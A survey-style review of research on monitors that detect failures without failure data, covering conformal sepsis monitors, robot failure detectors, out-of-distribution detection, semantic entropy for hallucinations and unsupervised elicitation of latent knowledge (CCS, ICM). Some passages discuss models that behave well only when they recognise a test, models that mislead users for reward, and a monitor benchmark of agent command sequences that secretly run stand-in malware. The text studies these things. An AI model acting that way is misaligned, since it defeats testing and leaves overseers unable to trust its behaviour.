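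Tests of this kind also react to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, whose risk is easier to predict, no alarm is needed. The paper's monitor, also called WATCH, first tries to correct for a change in the patients by weighting the calibration data. It raises an alarm if the scores still look wrong, as they might if a new microbe made children unusually ill. A second test uses only the patients' characteristics, which helps to show whether the patients or the disease has changed.

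WATCH therefore tests the two assumptions of weighted conformal prediction, that patients with the same characteristics have the same distribution of results and that the weights are correct. It needs the true result for each case. When Prinster and colleagues changed the relation between inputs and results in three datasets, WATCH took 116, 173 and 190 cases on average to raise an alarm, while a comparable earlier method took between 537 and 803. This is a large improvement, but a hospital could still treat more than a hundred patients on the basis of a faulty model before the alarm went off. The 1% limit applies only to false alarms and doesn't ensure that the monitor will detect every harmful change.

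The first four versions of the WATCH paper also left out an assumption that one of its theorems needs. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected the theorem and published a counterexample with three observations. The missing assumption, *bag sufficiency*, allows each new observation to depend on which values came before, but not on their order. It holds for the independent data that WATCH's main test assumes, so the correction does not affect the experiments. An AI agent whose next action depends on its most recent one would generally violate bag sufficiency.

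## Can a monitor detect failures it has never been shown?

A monitor can detect many kinds of failure without any examples of them, as long as failures look different from successes in the signals it receives. Developers cannot establish that difference from data on successes alone, so they have to assume it or check it against real failures.

### A monitor built from successful runs

Xu and colleagues designed their monitor for robots that learn by copying human demonstrations. Such robots fail in too many ways to list. In one simulated task, an arm had to put a square nut on a peg. It sometimes dropped the nut early or late, left it tilted on the peg, or never picked it up.

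Xu and colleagues compared nine ways to calculate the monitor's score. One of them uses two neural networks. The first has random settings that never change, so its output is meaningless but always the same for a given input. The second learns to copy that output on recordings of successful runs. The score is the difference between the two outputs, which tends to be larger when the scene is unfamiliar.

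The score that did well most often, logpZO, uses a network trained to turn observations from successful runs into random noise. For a familiar observation, the network's output Z, a list of numbers, should look like a typical draw from a bell curve. The score is |Z|², the squared length of Z, and a very high value means the observation is unlike those in successful runs.

A program then sets the threshold from a separate collection of successful runs:

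1. It splits the runs into two groups.
2. It calculates the average score of the first group at each moment of the task.
3. For each run in the second group, it finds the largest deviation from that average at any moment.
4. It chooses a margin that covers 95% of these deviations and adds it to the average.

Suppose the average score is 3 after ten seconds and 5 after twenty, when the robot's arms hide part of the towel. If the margin is 2, the thresholds are 5 and 7, so a score of 6 sets off the alarm after ten seconds but not after twenty. In a second version, the margin also varies during the task.

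Xu and colleagues tested the monitor on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. In simulation, they also moved the camera up by 10 cm partway through a run. On the real robots, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula next to it, or used a green towel after the robot had trained with white and grey ones.

They report a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures that set off the alarm and the share of successes that don't, so guessing gives 50%. The alarm usually came before a successful run would have ended, early enough for someone to step in. These are useful results for a monitor that learned nothing from failures, though it still makes many mistakes.

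### How failures influenced the design

The claim to need no failure data is true of training and calibration, which use only runs that someone has marked as successful. For the nut task, Xu and colleagues used 898 such runs to set one threshold.

What counts as a success is partly a matter of judgment. When Xu and colleagues calibrated the monitor under normal conditions and then changed the conditions on the real robots, most of the scores led to far too many false alarms, in some cases on nearly every successful run. They note that these successes were often slow or jerky and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. Relabeling them that way would raise the monitor's measured accuracy without changing the monitor. The alternative is to recalibrate for each new setting, which requires collecting successful runs there first.

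Failures also seem to have influenced some design choices. Several scores could use the robot's observations, its planned actions or both, and Xu and colleagues chose between these "based on empirical performance". They don't specify which runs they used, but measuring how well a score detects failures requires examples of failures. They also describe the 5% false-alarm limit as a good tradeoff after comparing how many failures the monitor caught at ten limits. This comparison probably made little difference, since 5% is a conventional choice.

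A bigger problem is that the accuracy figures average the best result any score achieved in each setting, and no score was best everywhere. Even logpZO was among the top three in only 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation. A user without failure data would have to pick one score in advance and could expect somewhat lower accuracy.

The guarantee on false alarms was also slightly weaker on the real robots. By the usual conformal argument, a 5% limit requires at least 19 runs in the second group. Five of the eight robot settings had between 12 and 18, so the lowest limit they could support was 5.3 to 7.7%.

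### Why a detection guarantee needs failures

Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), describes another monitor that uses no failure data. The robot plans its next few movements, carries out the first of them and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. The monitor measures how much the overlapping parts differ and adds this up over the run to get a score. A robot that plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again will soon have a high score.

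This score can't detect when a robot confidently does the wrong thing. In tests where robots mostly failed by stalling or drifting off course, it caught only 44% of failures. Agia therefore added a second detector, a commercial AI model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two detectors caught 93% of these failures, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. In 20 runs with a real robot that had to push a chair, the combined monitor caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm.

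The video model receives a written description of the task and a time limit. These are much easier to obtain than recordings of failures, but they are still knowledge about the task, even though the thesis abstract describes detection "without requiring failure data or task-specific supervision".

Agia's guarantee, like that of Xu and colleagues, covers only false alarms. According to the thesis, a guarantee of detecting failures would require both successful and failed runs for calibration. To see why, suppose that successful runs score between 0 and 5 in two factories. In the first factory, failed runs score 10. In the second, the gripper sometimes picks up the wrong part, which doesn't show on camera, so failed runs score the same as successful ones. A developer who has only successful runs will set the same threshold in both factories. If that threshold gives false alarms on 5% of successful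 runs, the monitor will detect every failure in the first factory but only 5% of failures in the second.

The developer also can't tell from successful runs which score to use. In one of Agia's tests, where a simulated robot pushes a block, the score based on disagreement between plans was the only one to exceed 90% balanced accuracy. On Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks, the same score was the best in 4 of 16 comparisons, but it usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have finished.

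*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about *hallucinations*, which are false statements by language models. The paper's detector receives an endless list of true statements and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement. The paper proves that this is as hard as working out exactly which statements are true, which earlier research had shown to be impossible for most collections of possible worlds.

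In a standard example from that earlier research, a language model produces every statement in an infinite numbered series. Either all the statements are true, or only the first n are, where n is unknown. Suppose the detector has received statements 1 to 50 many times. Statement 51 may be false, or it may be true and not have come up yet. If the detector reports that the model hallucinates, statement 51 may come next, and the same problem then arises with statement 52. When all the statements are true, an unlucky order can make the detector keep changing its answer forever.

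Karbasi and colleagues also prove that detection becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds if the list includes false statements marked as false. This supports using labelled failures, but the list must eventually cover every possible statement, and the proof sets no limit on how long that takes. The proof therefore doesn't show that a hundred labelled failures would be enough for a robot's monitor.

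### A monitor that uses labelled failures

Some developers collect the labels. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, then on 52 or 100 runs in which people had marked the stage of the task, any failures and when it was completed. They accurately call the method "label-efficient", which is a comparative claim.

A few dozen more labelled runs greatly improved failure detection. Ajith and colleagues measured this by *average precision*, which is high if most alarms are real even when the threshold is low enough to catch most failures. Average precision rose from 45.9% with 52 labelled runs to 72.0% with 100. In 40 trials of a real packing task, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures and never triggered a recovery by mistake.

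| Monitor | Labelled runs | Other knowledge | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Successful runs | A choice of score and of what it measures | Limits false alarms |
| Agia | Successful runs | A description of the task and a time limit | Limits false alarms from the score based on plans |
| Ajith and colleagues | 52 or 100 runs with stages, failures and completion marked | The task instruction and unlabelled recordings | None |

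The three sets of results are not comparable, because the robots, tasks and measures all differ. The labelled training data also included the packing task, so the trial doesn't show how well Ajith and colleagues' monitor would detect a new kind of failure. Xu and colleagues avoid failure data partly because a detector that learns from particular failures may miss others.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

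Monitors that learn only from successes use a form of *out-of-distribution detection*, meaning they flag unfamiliar inputs. Researchers developed many of its methods on image classifiers, where the tuning problem is easier to study.

One early method, ODIN, appeared in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). An image classifier produces a number fᵢ for each category i, such as "cat" or "lorry", and converts these numbers into confidences that add up to 1. ODIN does the conversion with the formula

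pᵢ = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. It also alters the image very slightly. If the highest confidence is still below a threshold, ODIN flags the image as unfamiliar. With good settings, both steps widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

The developers needed unfamiliar images to find good settings. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the original versions of ODIN and another leading method had settings tuned separately for each set of unfamiliar images in the tests. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) warns that such tuning can make a detector look better than it would perform in use, where nobody knows what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. The problem was less serious for ODIN's temperature setting, since any high value worked about equally well.

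*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposed a fairer test with three datasets. The first contains familiar images, the second contains unfamiliar images for tuning the detector, and the third contains different unfamiliar images for the final test. The detector is therefore tested on images that its developers did not prepare it for.

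On OpenOOD, the standard benchmark that Mondal and colleagues used, developers no longer tune a detector separately for each test. But they tune it on images from TinyImageNet or OpenImage-O, depending on the classifier, and the tests include other images from the same collection.

The choice of tuning images matters most for detectors with several settings. Mondal and colleagues tuned one such detector, VRA, on images of random noise, then tested whether it could distinguish the kind of images a classifier was trained on from those of a similar dataset. Its AUROC was 0.72. This rose to 0.86 when they used their proposed method, which tunes the detector on categories withheld from the training data. A simpler detector with one setting scored 0.90 either way.

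The results on ImageNet-1K, the largest dataset, only partly support the conjecture that tuning on hidden categories also prepares a detector for very different inputs. Compared with the benchmark's usual tuning, tuning on hidden categories gave slightly better results on similar inputs for four of five detectors, but worse results on very different inputs for all five. The biggest drop was small, from 0.95 to 0.92, and the usual tuning had an advantage because OpenImage-O was one of the three sets of very different inputs.

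*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that learning to detect out-of-distribution inputs is impossible under several sets of conditions, then identifies practical situations in which those conditions don't hold and learning is possible. Some restriction is necessary because no detector could pick out unfamiliar inputs that look exactly like familiar ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more optimistic conclusions by using a looser definition of learnability. The stricter definition requires a single number of training examples that is enough in every situation the theory allows. The looser one lets that number depend on the situation, which makes OOD detection learnable in several cases where it otherwise isn't. This is progress, but a developer who doesn't know which situation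 applies won't know when the detector has had enough data.

A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs perfectly could still be poor at detecting failures, because a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar room and fail in a familiar one. In Agia's tests, a robot had to close boxes of unfamiliar shapes and sizes. Three methods compared its camera images with those from earlier successful runs, and all three raised the alarm on every run, including the successful ones. The score based on disagreement between plans caught 99% of the failures and raised the alarm on 7% of the successes.

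### Disagreement between answers

A language model can also fail without any visible sign. It picks each word partly at random, so its answers to the same question can vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this variation as a sign that the model may be guessing. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

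*Semantic entropy* measures this variation in three steps:

1. The language model answers the same question ten times.
2. A second model compares the answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.
3. A program calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups.

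In the simplest version, if a share p of the answers falls in each group, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p ln p.

If seven of ten answers fall in one group, two in another and one in a third, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. If the answers split evenly between two groups, it is about 0.69. If all ten fall in one group, it is 0. High values suggest that an answer is unreliable.

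Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biology, search-engine questions and school mathematics. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. A classifier trained on answers labelled right or wrong reached 0.687, and the same entropy calculation without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.691.

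According to the abstract, the method works "without a priori knowledge of the task". This is fair insofar as it needs no labelled answers and works on new subjects without adjustment. But the second model has to separate differences in meaning that matter from those that don't, and that depends on the task. When asked when a British broadcaster had launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method counted these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable, though the distinction might be right for a historian who needs the exact day. Farquhar and colleagues also chose GPT-3.5 for the comparisons partly because its judgments agreed well with people's.

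### Errors that don't vary

The more important assumption is that wrong answers vary. Suppose a parent asks whether a six-month-old baby can have honey, which can cause botulism in infants. One language model replies ten times that a little honey is fine. Another replies ten times that babies under one shouldn't have any. Each set of replies has a semantic entropy of −1 × ln 1 = 0, so the method treats the dangerous answer and the correct one as equally reliable. Sampling more replies wouldn't help if each model kept giving the same answer.

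In their abstract, Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only *confabulations*, which are arbitrary errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the main text, they exclude misconceptions learned from training data, systematic reasoning mistakes, and cases where a model misleads the user in pursuit of a reward. Their tests counted every kind of error, so the method's success also suggests that arbitrary errors were common in the models of the time.

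In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) later measured how well the method does on the errors it excludes, using four language models' answers to science and trivia questions. They called an error *self-consistent* if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the original wrong one. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors where the answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is roughly as good as guessing or worse.

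This result follows largely from the definition, since Tan and colleagues sorted the errors by the same property that semantic entropy measures. Semantic entropy can do worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors because correct answers sometimes vary a little, while these errors don't. Their findings on model size are more informative. As models became larger, errors that varied became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

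*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a test of semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, without sorting errors by consistency. TruthfulQA's questions were chosen because people often get them wrong through common misconceptions. Wrong answers had somewhat higher semantic entropy than right ones on average (0.115 against 0.060), but the AUROC was only 0.58. The method would probably do better on questions that weren't chosen this way.

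Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and this may make their errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) studied two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that let users switch this reasoning on or off. Each model answered every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question were identical. For example, if three of a model's four wrong answers are the same, 3 of the 6 possible pairs match, so the chance is 50%.

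Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons between the modes. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 30% to 49%. Althoubi also compared the modes using only questions on which both had produced at least two errors. The figure still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data, so the increase wasn't just because the models got different questions wrong in the two modes.

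Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions they answered correctly less than half the time fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. A user would therefore see fewer errors, but disagreement between answers would be a weaker sign of the errors that remained. Both models are small by current standards, so the size of the effect in the strongest models is unknown.

A second model can catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that when one model made a self-consistent error on a question, a model from another developer consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They trained classifiers on the activations of both models, using answers marked right or wrong. For one model's self-consistent errors on science questions, adding the second model's activations raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. This approach needs labelled errors and assumes that the two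 models don't share misconceptions.

### What outputs alone can show

Like semantic entropy, many safety tests of language models use only the model's answers. Suppose testers ask a model 1,000 questions about making biological weapons and it refuses them all. The model may refuse every such question, or it may refuse only those that look like a test. The testers would see the same 1,000 refusals in both cases, so no analysis of these outputs can show which explanation is right.

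The same problem arises when a model appears to be dangerous. If it answers all 1,000 questions correctly, it may have the relevant skills, or it may have memorized those particular answers and be unable to help with anything else. More questions can rule out some explanations, but others will always remain that differ only in what they predict for questions nobody has asked.

These explanations aren't equally likely, and it would be a strange coincidence if a model had memorized exactly the right 1,000 answers. But a tester who dismisses that possibility is relying on knowledge of how developers train models as well as the outputs. Two people who disagree about whether a model could learn to recognize tests may therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

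Testers can draw a firmer conclusion if they pick their questions at random from those that users ask. If the model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 such questions, the testers can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than about 0.3% of all users' questions harmfully. If users ask a million questions a day, that could still mean up to about 3,000 harmful answers a day. This estimate holds only if users keep asking the same kinds of questions, the testers can recognize a harmful answer, and the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Looking at the model's activations could help to check the last condition, but only if researchers know which activations to look for.

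## Can a language model's knowledge be found without labelled answers?

Sometimes it can. Several methods that use no labelled answers have done well on standard tests, but they pick out whichever yes-or-no feature stands out most inside the model, which isn't always whether a statement is true.

People usually train a chatbot by writing good answers for it to imitate or by rating its answers. Both require someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. If a model proposes a proof that no mathematician can follow, raters can only judge whether it looks right, so training may teach the model to be convincing. A probe trained on the raters' labels would learn their mistakes along with their correct judgments.

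A language model that repeats a popular myth may also have learned, from other texts, that the myth is false. Researchers call such information *latent knowledge*, and they can study it without settling whether a model believes anything. They hope to read it from the model's activations without asking people which answers are right.

### How contrast-consistent search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

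1. The researchers write each question out twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a *contrast pair*. One is true and the other false, but nobody marks which.
2. They run both texts through the language model and record its activations.
3. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the clearest difference within each pair would be the last word.
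4. They train a probe that turns the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true.

If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, training looks for the probe with the lowest average value, or *loss*, of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term penalises low confidence and is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in the first example, and outputs "yes" if this average is above 0.5.

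Burns and colleagues argue that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Their probes averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labelled answers.

They also tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers before each question, such as that telescopes work by using beams from the eye. This cut one model's direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They found that correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the model may have performed worse because the prompt was unusual, not because it was giving false answers to questions it knew.

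The paper states that the method requires a model that can judge whether a text is true and actually does so as it reads. Burns and colleagues also balanced the two possible answers in every dataset, and they did not test the method on models that lie.

### Why other features pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. (Farquhar later worked on semantic entropy too, with other colleagues.) For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. Now take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two terms become:

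- consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0
- confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0

The loss is zero, the lowest possible value. The probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h, so the probe answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters. A perfect truth probe also has a loss of zero, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the truth probe.

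The theorem shows only that such a probe exists. A simple probe can use only features that the model already represents in a suitable form, and the parity of the letter count is unlikely to be one of them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that training would find the wrong probe in practice, so they ran experiments to test this.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

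In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave a language model with 70 billion parameters film reviews, each followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. The label-free probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The researchers trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values, and many identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

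Both texts in a pair end with the same word, but that word can still affect the probe because, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains, a model can also represent combinations of features. A probe could give a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and a low one to the other two combinations. Exactly one text in every pair then gets a high probability, as the loss requires.

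Stray words such as "banana" seldom appear in real data, so the second experiment instead added an opinion to each review, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether the same word appeared twice. For a model with extra training in following instructions, the prompt had to repeat Alice's view several times to produce the effect.

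In the third experiment, the model had to choose the topic of a text on which Alice gave no opinion. Earlier examples in the prompt showed that Alice dislikes capitalism and avoids the answer "company". When the topic was a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. A user who checked such a probe only on animals and films would find nothing wrong. Two simpler label-free methods remained accurate in this experiment.

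Probes trained on labelled answers worked well throughout, so the information about the right answer was still there. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues repeated the experiments on other models in their "Cluster-norm" paper. They also found that random words and Alice's opinion could distract probes trained without labels, but the opinion had a weaker effect, and they couldn't reproduce the result about companies.

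### The pull of salience

The distracting features were *salient*, meaning they stood out strongly in the model's activations. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why CCS favours them. The confidence term requires probabilities close to 0 or 1, which a probe can produce most easily from a feature along which the activations vary a lot.

They tested this by removing each term in turn. On a dataset that compares numbers, CCS was 100% accurate with both terms or with the confidence term alone, but only 66% accurate with the consistency term alone. The consistency term, which expresses the logic of truth, therefore contributed little to its accuracy. Similarly, in Burns and colleagues' own results, a much simpler method, which finds the direction in which the differences within pairs vary most, was almost as accurate as CCS (70.1% compared with 71.2%).

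Truth is often the most salient difference within a contrast pair, because researchers write the pairs to differ in little else. Where other differences remain, the method is unreliable. Across nine datasets, Schouten and Bloem found average accuracies from 54% to 100%, with the lowest on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They propose looking for directions along which a pair's activations are close to opposite, relative to how much activations vary overall. This performs about as well as CCS and doesn't depend on random starting values, but it can't distinguish truth from another feature that differs within every pair.

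### Which side means "true"?

CCS can sort statements into two groups without labels, but it can't determine which group is true. Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the loss unchanged, much as reversing both Ana's preferences and her planner left her choice of tea unchanged. Burns and colleagues calculated the test accuracy both ways and kept the higher figure, so a probe that was right 30% of the time would have counted as 70% accurate.

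This uses the true answers for only one choice per test, which is very little information compared with training on hundreds of labels. The paper also describes a way to avoid using them at all. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group that the combined statement falls into is therefore the false one. Burns and colleagues say this is possible in principle if the model can handle combined statements, but they did not use it for their main results.

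A developer could also use a few easy questions with known answers to decide which side of a probe means "true", provided that side stays the same. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. Of 100 CCS probes, 70 were at least 90% accurate on general factual questions with no conversation beforehand. After longer conversations, these probes often did worse than chance on general questions. In those cases, a developer who had fixed the direction at the start would have been right more often by reversing the probe's answers.

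### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. A program searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. For example, if the task is to mark solutions to maths problems as true or false, the model can predict labels more confidently when they depend on whether the solutions are correct than when they are random and have no pattern to pick up.

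The program gives each set of labels the score

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ and all other labelled examples) − I,

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, I counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts. If the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −10.5. At 0.5 each, it is about −69.3. The program must also penalize contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as true, because otherwise it could get a high score by labelling everything "true".

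The search usually starts with eight random labels. At each step, the program picks an example, gives it the label the model considers most likely, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, which helps the search escape from a bad start. Developers can then train the model on the finished labels.

Wen and colleagues compared the method with CCS and with training on labels that came with the datasets:

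| Task | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels are correct answers for the first two tasks and one person's judgment per example for the third. The CCS figures overstate how well CCS works without labels, because Wen and colleagues used the true answers to choose the best layer of the network and the better direction. On another task, identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM's accuracy was about 80%, compared with 60% for people.

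A chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with ICM scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. An earlier announcement, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, reported that an assistant based on a weaker model, Haiku 3.5, beat its human-supervised counterpart. Good human labels seem to have been more useful for the stronger model. When trained on 5,000 comparisons, the Claude 4 Sonnet model that judged replies was less accurate on average with ICM labels than with human labels.

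The labels' coherence seems to matter as well as their accuracy. Wen and colleagues got worse results with labels that were just as accurate but had random errors. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found the same on four other datasets, with ICM about eight points ahead on two opinion surveys. This is good evidence that the method does more than tolerate noise. But a model would presumably also learn the wrong concept well from a coherent set of labels for it.

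Wen and colleagues designed a task to show where their method, ICM, fails. They imagined a user who loves poems about the sun and generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. The instructions asked only which poem was better, so the model couldn't learn the user's taste. ICM did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that it can't bring out a concept unless it is "salient" to the model. The paper gives this result its own section, but the abstract doesn't mention the failure or the salience requirement.

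### A leak in the consistency rule

The ICM results looked so good that Wen and colleagues suspected they had accidentally trained on the true labels. They reran the method on a copy of the data without labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, later found a less obvious way that true labels may have leaked into the method.

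TruthfulQA contains several answers to each question. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule against contradictions required two answers to have the same label exactly when their true labels were the same. Suppose a question asks for the largest city of some kind, and three of the answers are wrong cities. Under the rule, all three must be labelled true or all three false, so if the model correctly labels one false, it must also label the other two false. All three being true also looks unlikely, because only one city can be the largest. Deleting the label column would not remove this information if the groups stayed in the data. Shrivastava and colleagues say that this leak of label information may explain part of the TruthfulQA result, but they don't know how much.

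They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and the original settings. On the Alpaca data, the labels' accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. A user without labelled answers wouldn't know to stop at the peak.

Much simpler methods did nearly as well. On the maths and Alpaca tasks, Shrivastava and colleagues removed contradictions from the model's own first guesses and trained the model on the result, which almost matched training on true labels. On Alpaca, showing the model a single example with a random label worked nearly as well as showing it several correctly labelled ones. These results support the idea that pretrained models already contain a lot of usable knowledge. They also suggest that the standard tests are too easy to show whether a label-free method would work on questions people can't answer.

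### Harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier datasets had three convenient properties: no feature was more salient than truth, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer the model could give. They built harder tests using datasets that lack each of these properties.

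For the first problem, they gave the model a maths question with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked which was better. In one version, the prompt included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2. The professor's answer was probably more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

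The distraction can also occur naturally. Canavan and colleagues tested the methods on political statements labelled as factually correct or incorrect, and as left-wing or right-wing. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

For the second problem, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands from an AI agent. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware while supposedly doing another job. A company looking for such attacks would have mostly safe examples, so they trained the methods on data that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. When the data were 99% or 100% safe, no label-free method had an AUROC above 0.75, so each would rank a safe sequence as more suspicious than a malicious one at least a quarter of the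 time.

A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that results were already poor with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as length. The dataset is also flawed because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could partly succeed by detecting which model wrote the commands.

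Imbalanced training data can make CCS fail because researchers subtract the averages for the "Yes" and "No" texts. If every claim in the data is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so the subtraction removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words. As expected, CCS did much worse on maths when all the training solutions were correct. The same argument applies when they are all incorrect, but CCS then did as well as with balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

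The third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would score the opinions about halfway between clearly true and clearly false. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but all the label-free methods were about as confident on politics as on maths. One of them marked every liberal opinion as correct.

Canavan and colleagues used true answers to choose the layer where CCS worked best on the original maths problems, from which they took activations, and to give each label-free probe the direction with the higher AUROC. A real user would have to guess both the layer and the direction, so these choices mostly favour the methods under test and make their failures more convincing. The choice of layer may slightly exaggerate the drop on the modified maths problems, because it suited the originals.

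Canavan and colleagues tested a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute. It repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples, and in earlier work its labels were about as accurate as ICM's. They did not test any method that retrains the whole model, so ICM might cope better than these results suggest.

### Can the methods be repaired?

Laurito and colleagues propose *cluster normalization* to reduce the effect of distracting features. The method averages the activations of the two texts in each pair, which should cancel out truth and leave what the texts have in common, such as "Banana". It then groups similar pairs and subtracts the averages within each group. This raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% with random words in the prompts, and from 56% to 77% with Alice's opinion. The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about truth. It made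 no difference in cases where the probes' performance depended on the wording of the prompt. It also did not appreciably improve results when Canavan and colleagues tried it on the maths problems with a professor's opinion.

Researchers can also combine many probes, in the hope that some of them track truth. Canavan and colleagues built such *ensembles* from up to 256 probes. One kind avoided detecting political leaning by mistake in the fact-checking task, but failed on a similar task with online comments, where the methods tended to detect toxicity even when the question in the prompt was about sexual content.

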